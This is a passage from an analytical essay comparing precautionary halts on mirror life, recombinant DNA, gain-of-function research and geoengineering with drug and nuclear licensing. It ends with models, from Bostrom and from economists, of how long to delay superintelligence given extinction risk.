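Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Its parts would still fit together, so a mirror copy of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would grow as well as the original on suitable food. Scientists might be able to make such an organism in a laboratory, but evolution could not, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

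The danger is that the immune system might not stop mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise bacteria with receptors that fit molecules on the bacteria's surface, as a glove fits a hand, and many of these receptors would not fit the mirror versions. Immune cells also cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps prompt the body to make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system usually kills the ordinary bacteria that constantly leak into the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply.

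The microbiologist David Relman compares people's vulnerability to mirror microbes with inherited immune defects that kill children early in life even when doctors give them antibiotics, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Everyone would in effect have such a defect, but only towards mirror microbes. Because the infection would not depend on special adaptations to one host, it might kill many species of animals and plants.

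Outside the body, viruses and predatory microbes limit the growth of bacterial populations. The viruses could not infect mirror cells, and many of the predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would have less food, since they could not use most of the sugars and amino acids that other organisms leave behind. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and *E. coli* can live on those alone. Engineers could also give mirror bacteria the genes to digest ordinary glucose.

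Experiments or established biology support many of these steps, but nobody has tested the whole chain. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They say only that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, but that is enough for a consensus standard to apply.

### How the warning came about

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that nobody in the room was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that ordinary life would have no defence against mirror organisms, but few people followed up on this. *Danger in the mirror*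 (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells.

Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying the danger with a grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his worries to Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. They failed, and published a 299-page technical report along with the article.

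This is better evidence than the collider reviews, which came from people who wanted the projects to go ahead. Several of the reviewers in this case were arguing against their own research, and most had been sceptical at first. But the organisers recruited them one by one through private conversations, and people who remained unconvinced had little reason to sign. The signatures therefore show that the argument persuaded many able specialists, but not what share of all specialists it would persuade.

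Adamala and colleagues want governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to refuse to pay for it. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Safeguards would not exempt a project. A bacterium that depended on a nutrient found only in laboratories might not spread by itself, but once it existed, someone could remove that dependence fairly easily. They propose no new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, on most work to build ordinary cells from scratch, or on research into how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

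The proposal has four of the five parts of a consensus standard: a trigger, a burden of proof on the builders, a list of prohibited steps, and a condition for lifting the prohibition. It does not specify whom the builders must convince or who decides whether their evidence is compelling.

### How many experts agree

In February 2025, a conference at Asilomar in California marked fifty years since a famous meeting there on genetic engineering. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an entreaty against creating mirror life until research has shown convincingly that the dangers are not severe, according to Think Global Health. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the conference produced 27 such entreaties and that each needed the support of only 10 percent of attendees. About 300 people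 attended, so the signatures amount to roughly a third of the conference, which is far above the minimum but doesn't prove consensus.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, asked for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. Neither body can bind governments. In February 2026, Ireland reported that the major scientific bodies had still not declared a moratorium. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who considers a halt on deliberate attempts to make mirror life "a simple ask".

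Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports a live poll of 125 biosafety officers, life scientists, ethicists and policy staff that gives a different impression. The respondents answered as follows.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would it be to create mirror life? | Don't know 36%, slightly 3%, moderately 27%, very 18%, extremely 16%, not at all 0% |
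| Should research explicitly aimed at creating it be prohibited at this stage? | Unsure 42%, no 31%, yes 27% |

More of these people opposed a prohibition than supported one, although nobody considered mirror life free of risk. Many were not specialists in the relevant biology, and some may have thought a legal ban was premature while nobody was trying to make the organisms. But under a consensus standard, the first question, about risk, matters more. Because 36 percent didn't know and 61 percent saw at least a moderate risk, the group had not agreed that the technology is safe, and building it would stay prohibited.

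### The dissenters

The chemist David Perrin thinks the warning exaggerates the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he notes that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant pathogens, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of other antibiotics fairly easily. But computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror organisms. Even if Perrin is right about the drugs, they would protect only patients and perhaps livestock, because nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

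Other sceptics doubt that the danger is urgent. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The biotechnologist Andy Ellington puts them at "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity. *Moderately Skeptical of Risks of Mirror Biology*, an online essay, argues that they add little to the danger of biological weapons, because anyone able to engineer a deadly mirror pathogen could more easily engineer an ordinary one. These are reasons to give mirror life a lower priority, but they do not show that it would be safe, so only an objection like Perrin's could eventually lead to the prohibition being lifted.

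Biologists can test some of these claims without making a mirror organism. For instance, they can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, or feed ordinary bacteria mirror sugars and amino acids, which puts those bacteria in the same position as mirror bacteria living on ordinary food. If many species grew badly on such food, mirror bacteria would be less likely to spread. So the condition for lifting the ban is at least partly testable, although experiments on parts may never satisfy people who fear how a whole organism would evolve in the wild. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants in a 2025 workshop wanted a research agenda to narrow their disagreements, and one noted a lack of significant evidence for judging the threat.

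### Where to draw the line

The most practical dispute of 2026 was over mirror ribosomes. A ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with strands of RNA. Kate Adamala, the lead signatory of the 2024 article, would stop before making a mirror ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly easy. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce drugs more cheaply than chemists can, and he sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, but could accept it if nobody put it into a cell. Even Ellington, who doubts the danger, told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

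Sebastian Oehm, another signatory, argues that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because a small breach would put the world at risk. But moving the line further back from a finished organism prohibits a larger amount of useful work. At a 2026 debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow lines are easier to agree on and enforce, so they may protect more in practice than a broad framework that governments never adopt.

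Even stopping at the ribosome would leave much of the work toward mirror life unrestricted. Oehm says mirror life needs ingredients, which are the mirror molecules, and a recipe for assembling a cell from non-living parts. In July 2026, Adamala's own laboratory announced simple synthetic cells of ordinary handedness that feed, grow and reproduce (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026, New York Times), though Adamala hesitates to call them alive. The 2024 article explicitly allowed most such research, which has great scientific value but also brings the recipe closer. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, the same range the signatories gave almost two years earlier.

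Agreement on mirror life came more easily than it would for most technologies. Oehm points out that scientists can give up mirror bacteria, which are very dangerous and not very useful, and still keep mirror molecules, which are very useful and not very dangerous. The signatories know of no researcher still trying to make mirror life, so no known laboratory would have to close. They also had at least a decade to discuss it. Mirror life nearly meets Gardiner's condition that people should care little about the gains they give up, but very few technologies people are eager to build would meet it.

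### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had halted their own work once before. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The postponement was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

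That "or" made the condition much easier to meet than a consensus on safety. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to its estimated danger. They did not agree that the experiments were harmless, and Ornes notes that Nobel laureates argued on both sides. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that also matched containment to estimated danger. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that the participants started setting guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

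No scientist is known to have broken the pause, but it lasted only about seven months, and everyone knew that a meeting would reconsider it. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the participants had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The panel let the work proceed with extra conditions.

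Reassuring evidence arrived after the research had resumed. In a high-security laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that the mice almost never became infected and that handling the cloned DNA was safer than handling the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages. Berg's letter had asked scientists to postpone this experiment, among others, so a strict consensus standard might have prohibited a test that did much to produce the consensus.

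### Gain-of-function research

Virologists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to study how it might evolve, which critics call gain-of-function research. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. They lifted it themselves, though many critics still objected.

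In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers to pause existing work. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, for which it commissioned an assessment of risks and benefits, but nobody was required to show that the experiments were safe.

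The halt applied only to federal money. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them, partly because some were needed to prepare for outbreaks. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, in which a panel weighed each project's dangers against its expected benefits. Virologists and their critics still disagreed about both the dangers and the benefits.

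The policy has kept changing since then. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules, to take effect a year later. The day before they did, President Trump ordered officials to replace them within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. In about ten years, American policy went from a pause to case-by-case review and back to a pause, mostly because of accidents, a pandemic and changes of government rather than a change in expert consensus.

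In *Spineless Again*, the advocacy group Biosafety Now complains that participants at Asilomar in 2025 could agree about mirror life but not about research on dangerous pathogens, which is already happening in American laboratories. This is less surprising than the post suggests, because the researchers who gave up mirror bacteria lost mainly a future goal, whereas virologists have careers and laboratories and can plausibly claim to be preventing pandemics.

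### Geoengineering

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that almost every country has joined, produced the broadest of these halts, which covered geoengineering. Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying particles into the upper air to reflect sunlight. In October 2010, at a meeting in Nagoya, Japan, the treaty's members invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place until there was an "adequate scientific basis" to justify it and the risks had been appropriately considered. They made an exception for small studies in controlled settings.

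This wording resembles the consensus standard but is weaker. The decision is not legally binding, the United States never joined the treaty, and nobody is responsible for deciding when the scientific basis is adequate. Activists still called the decision a moratorium. The same meeting also considered artificial organisms. At a preparatory session in May, a delegate from the Philippines had argued that nobody should release synthetic life until open scientific assessments were complete, according to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010). The members only urged governments to apply the precautionary approach to such releases.

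No country has tried to cool the planet, but small breaches were easy. In 2012 a private company tipped about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific off Canada, hoping to feed plankton and revive salmon. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets, which had consulted hardly anyone, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Harvard scientists, who had consulted an advisory committee, spent years planning to release a very small amount of material from a balloon and measure the effects. They abandoned the project in 2024 without a flight, after opposition from indigenous and environmental groups. The decision in Nagoya was at most a background reason, but these cases suggest that a halt without enforcement may mainly restrain people who care about criticism, who are probably also the people most likely to learn something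 useful.

The four cases differ most in what would end the halt.

| Case | Who called the halt | What would lift it | Did it hold? | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Specialists, some with plans to build it | Compelling evidence that it is not extraordinarily dangerous | So far, but nobody can build it yet | A little about immunity and antibiotics; tests continue |
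| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Specialists | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Yes, for about seven months | How to match containment to danger; evidence of safety came later |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | The US government | A new policy on funding | Mostly, with exceptions, for federal money | The main risks and benefits, but experts still disagreed |
| Geoengineering, since 2010 | Treaty members | An adequate scientific basis and consideration of the risks | No large projects; a few small breaches | Little from outdoor tests |

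None of these halts has ended because experts agreed that the technology was safe. The recombinant DNA pause ended with containment measures, and the gain-of-function pause ended with a review that weighed benefits against risks. Neither would have met the consensus standard. These cases therefore give some evidence about whether people obey a halt, but almost none about whether a field can reach the consensus on safety needed to lift one.

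### Licensing drugs and nuclear plants

Governments have far more experience with licensing, which also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must test it in stages and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it does not need to convince the medical profession. In November 2020, none of the FDA's eleven outside advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted that its one favourable trial was adequate evidence that it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. It based the approval on evidence that the drug reduced protein deposits in the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients.

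Nuclear regulators have overruled their advisers too. In 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission's safety committee reported that it lacked the information to be sure a new type of reactor, Fermi 1, could run safely near Detroit. The commission let the company start building anyway and said it would settle the question before the reactor operated. Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Fermi 1 received its operating licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The consensus standard would have stopped the project in 1956. Licensing instead let the company risk its own money on construction while the commission kept the power to refuse an operating licence, though refusal became harder once the company had spent a great deal.

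Licensing has one clear advantage over requiring scientific consensus, which is that a regulator must give the developer an answer. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and the company can challenge a refusal. A scientific field has no deadline, and none of its members is obliged to reach a verdict, so a developer could wait indefinitely without learning what evidence would be enough.

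But regulators can work this way because they can recover from some mistakes. The FDA can withdraw a drug that harms patients, and engineers can learn from one reactor's failure how to improve the others. A mirror bacterium that escaped into the wild would be impossible to recall. That justifies asking for more than one agency's approval, but a consensus standard could still include the useful parts of licensing, such as a named decision-maker, a published threshold and a right of appeal.

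### When a halt holds

The halts that scientists kept best required little of them. Berg and the others asked a fairly small community to postpone certain experiments for months, and the scientists depended on the same journals and funding agencies, so a breach would have been embarrassing and probably damaging. The gain-of-function pause lasted longer because the government controlled the money, but it also needed exceptions. The geoengineering decision covered the whole world but had no means of enforcement, and two small groups could ignore it. Mirror life has not been a real test yet because nobody is able to make a mirror organism. It will become one when a laboratory could make such an organism and has something to gain from it.

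These cases are also skewed towards success, because scientists tend to call for a halt when they expect colleagues to comply, and historians write more about Asilomar than about warnings that nobody heeded. *Decision Points* (Evans, 2025) notes that there have also been calls for a halt over human gene editing and over embryos that mix human and animal cells. The call over gene editing failed. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited human embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Most of his colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one scientist went ahead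 even though thousands of others held back.

With only four cases, even a perfect record would be weak evidence that such halts last. If four halts chosen at random had all held, an observer could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 53 percent of such halts fail. These four were not chosen at random, one has already had breaches, and none required people to give up a product that was already making large amounts of money.

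## What does waiting cost, and what does it gain?

None of those halts took away anything that people already depended on. Other precautions have, and economists have tried to count the deaths that followed. Researchers can't measure the losses from delaying advanced AI in the same way, so they use models instead. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades.

### Deaths from closing nuclear plants

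After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its other reactors within about fourteen months. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. People then heated their homes less, and more of them died in very cold weather, according to Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. The economists compared regions where prices rose by different amounts and estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so a similar effect everywhere would mean about 4,600 deaths.

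Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant and cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The shutdown therefore killed more people than the accident only if the estimate for the cities holds for the whole country. But the accident had already happened, and closing the other reactors could only prevent future ones, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with those that future accidents might have caused. The evacuation was also a precaution, so the deaths it caused arguably count as a harm of precaution, as the shutdown's do.

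He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, instead blame the Japanese government's campaigns to save electricity during the power shortage, which set different targets for different regions. Deaths rose with these campaigns, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Most of the saving came from the government's appeals rather than higher prices. If that is right, Japan might have avoided some of the deaths without restarting any reactors, for instance by telling elderly people to ignore the campaigns.

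Germany also reacted to Fukushima, closing almost half of its nuclear plants immediately and deciding to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would otherwise have run. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution, according to their abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Their published version (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Such a large revision by the same team shows how much these estimates depend on the model of what would have happened without the phase-out.

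Even the lower figure is hard to justify. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly €175 billion at the time. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the German closures would pay for themselves only if they prevented an accident of that size every 22 to 58 years, and Germany had run reactors for about half a century without one. A defender of the closures could reply that a worse accident is possible, or that the government should have closed coal plants first. The second reply is a good one, but anyone who makes it accepts that the harm from a precaution depends on what people use instead.

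### Lives lost to slow drug approval

People who argue for slow drug approval usually cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The FDA had delayed its approval, so few American children were affected. In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to prove that new drugs work. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated from earlier trends that more than twice as many new drugs would have appeared without this law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the number of new drugs had also fallen in Europe, where the law did not apply.

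In 1985 Dale Gieringer estimated that delays in approving new drugs caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade in the United States. He combined the typical American delay with estimates of how many lives new drugs save. He compared the result with the 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade that the FDA prevented by being stricter than foreign regulators. His estimate of deaths from delay spans a sixfold range because so little was known about the benefits of the delayed drugs.

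Estimates of the lives lost by delaying a drug depend on the drug being as good as it looks at the time, which is what regulators are waiting to find out. The pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that practolol, a heart drug British doctors were already prescribing, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. It then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

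Better evidence comes from a change in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated that faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Still, the reform probably helped on balance. It mainly shortened the time applications spent at the agency, when nobody was testing the drugs, and left the trials in place.

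In the nuclear cases, too, waiting harmed people and taught them little. Germany closed its reactors permanently, and did not do so to answer any question about reactor safety. If a drug works, delaying its use for a clinical trial also leads to deaths, but at the end of the trial doctors know whether it works.

### Bostrom's case for existing people

Nick Bostrom, who helped to formulate the unilateralist's curse, has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today may gain from accepting a large risk. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with the right goals might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

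His simplest calculation counts only people who already exist and asks how long they can expect to live. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

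(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If people had 60 more years to live with superintelligence, instead of 40 without it, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. It would rise to about 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. A temporary ban offers a third option, launching later at a lower risk, which Bostrom's timing model includes. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. In the model, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year before the launch. Waiting a year therefore deprives 2.5 percent of people of a very long life, but only if the launch would have succeeded. So if the current risk is *p*, a year's delay loses about 0.025 × (1 − *p*) and gains however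 much *p* falls that year.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year gains about 5 percentage points and loses 1.25, so it is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10 percent, another year gains only 1 point and loses 2.25. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 19 percent, and launching at that point is best under the model. Bostrom's formula gives these results for other rates of progress.

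| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. They are short when it improves very slowly, because waiting gains little, and when it improves very fast, because the work is soon done. Even after these waits, the launch risks in the table are startling. With progress of 5 percent a year, people following the model would accept almost a one in three chance that everyone dies.

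The model also overstates the number of deaths during a short delay. Deaths are concentrated in old age, and about 0.76 percent of humanity dies each year, not the 2.5 percent the model assumes. With the lower figure and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the formula puts the threshold for launching at a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19. The lower figure is too low for a wait of several decades, since most people now alive will be old by then.

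Bostrom argues that people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future or value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and should wait less if life after the launch would be much better. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so any single date favours some of them over others. His most important refinement lets the speed of safety research change over time. He expects it to be fastest just after a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and pausing there for a few months or years.

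### How a pause can go wrong

In the model, the only downside of a pause is lost time, but Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real one could do harm. It might come too early, achieve nothing and discredit later warnings. Research might move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Enforcement might require so much surveillance that it makes governments more authoritarian.

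His remarks on regulation apply directly to the consensus standard. He writes that rules permitting development once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban, but that officials may struggle to specify sensible criteria. He also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting another twenty years, their successors may be in the same position when that time is up and choose to wait again.

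Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are, and several depend on how the pause works. A company that delays its own launch while it is ahead needs no surveillance, and its pause ends when competitors catch up. But he notes that such a lead is currently a few months. A strict global agreement could last longer and keep research from moving elsewhere, but for the same reasons it would be the most likely to become permanent.

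### The break-even for one year

A cruder calculation avoids most of Bostrom's assumptions. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of a population of 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

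This estimate of the harm from waiting is high, and more realistic assumptions mostly lower it. Even a superintelligence would need time to test treatments and deliver them to villages without clinics. If it prevented half of the deaths in its first year, the break-even would fall to 0.38 points. A launch that kills everyone prevents no deaths, so a 20 percent risk of extinction would lower the original figure to 0.61 points. If the people saved gained 20 years each, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, counting years of life instead of deaths would also lower the original figure to 0.38 points. Other considerations raise the break-even. Superintelligence might relieve a great deal of nonfatal suffering, and it might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, that could happen during the delay.

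If the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a year of research would reduce it to 9 percent, waiting that year is worthwhile even for people who care only about those now alive. It would not be worthwhile for them if the research reduced the risk only to 9.5 percent.

### Counting future people

The balance changes greatly if future people count, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would hardly affect their number. If a safe future would contain another 100 billion people, the break-even is 62 million divided by 108 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points, thirteen times lower than before. With the 10^17 lives that Kent used in his estimate for particle colliders, it falls to less than one in a billion. The deaths during a delay then hardly affect the balance, and the main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first.

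Bostrom describes an earlier kind of model that counts only long-run survival. Under it, people should launch AI once another year of safety work would improve the odds of success by less than the chance that something else causes extinction that year. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, they should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1 percent. At the same rate of progress, Bostrom's timing model for existing people has them launch at 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is about nine years in the timing model and 38 in the earlier kind.

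Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. He says he left future generations out of the new paper to study one perspective at a time. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this justification. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since policymakers may read it as advice and a later paper on future generations might come too late.

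Philosophers have long disagreed about whether future people should count in this way. Many think that never existing harms no one, so the absence of future people should not be weighed against real deaths. But a person can accept that and still object to extinction, because people alive now have preferences about what happens after them. Parents want their children to grow up and have children, and many people want humanity to continue, for the sake of its art, its languages or simply its existence. Häggström complains that Bostrom's analysis considers almost only how long and how well people live, and ignores most of what they care about. He suspects that the average person, asked whether to accept a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, would think the question absurd.

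Critics on internet forums show what the model leaves out by comparing a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97 percent of people. The simple calculation treats the two as equal, because Bostrom allows *x*, in a footnote, to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet on most views the gamble with everyone's life is worse, because the killing would at least leave survivors who could rebuild. A defender can answer that killing people chosen by lottery is morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, and that the lottery leaves some people with everything and others with nothing. Those are fair distinctions, but a comparison of average life expectancies includes neither. Bostrom himself says that his models do not, on their own, support any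 particular policy.

Häggström's other objection concerns consent. A patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he does not insist on unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban. Requiring majority consent would add a second condition to the consensus standard, since experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for other people.

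Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that it includes only one operation. Researchers might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom agrees that people would then lose much less by waiting. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone a launch for fifty years.

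### Growth and the value of money

Bostrom measures gains in years of life, while economists more often measure them in income and tend to accept much less risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones begins with how much people already pay for safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of average income, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. Spread over twenty years, that risk could justify spending 5 percent of national income each year to remove it. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

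In Jones's full model, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. The amount depends on how effective the spending is. Safety spending can also shorten the wait, because laboratories that do twice as much useful research in a year need fewer years.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, examines how much of that risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. It compares a world that grows by 1.75 percent a year without advanced AI to one that grows by 30 percent a year with it, unless the AI kills everyone at the start. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion.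 When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total well-being approaches a ceiling.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

These figures assume that the planner discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year. (The paper's text once gives the third figure as 0.0028 percent, but its table lists 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28 percent.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, in line with most studies of how people behave. They also note that the leaders who will decide may be much less cautious than the people they decide for.

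The comparison is again with never building the technology, so it overstates the loss from a short delay. Under the same assumptions, and with a low starting risk, a one-year delay must reduce the chance of extinction by about 1.3 percentage points to break even if risk aversion is 1, but by only about 0.01 points if it is 1.5. The second figure is so small because, at that level of risk aversion, a rich society loses little by waiting to become much richer.

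Longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes do because extra money loses its value to people faster than extra years of life. In an earlier model, from 2024, Jones assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 1, people would run the AI for about 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that time, but with a risk aversion of 2 they would never switch it on. According to Bostrom's summary of that work, the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates. Economic growth is therefore a weak reason to hurry for anyone with ordinary attitudes to money, and a stronger case has to rest on medical advances.

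### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

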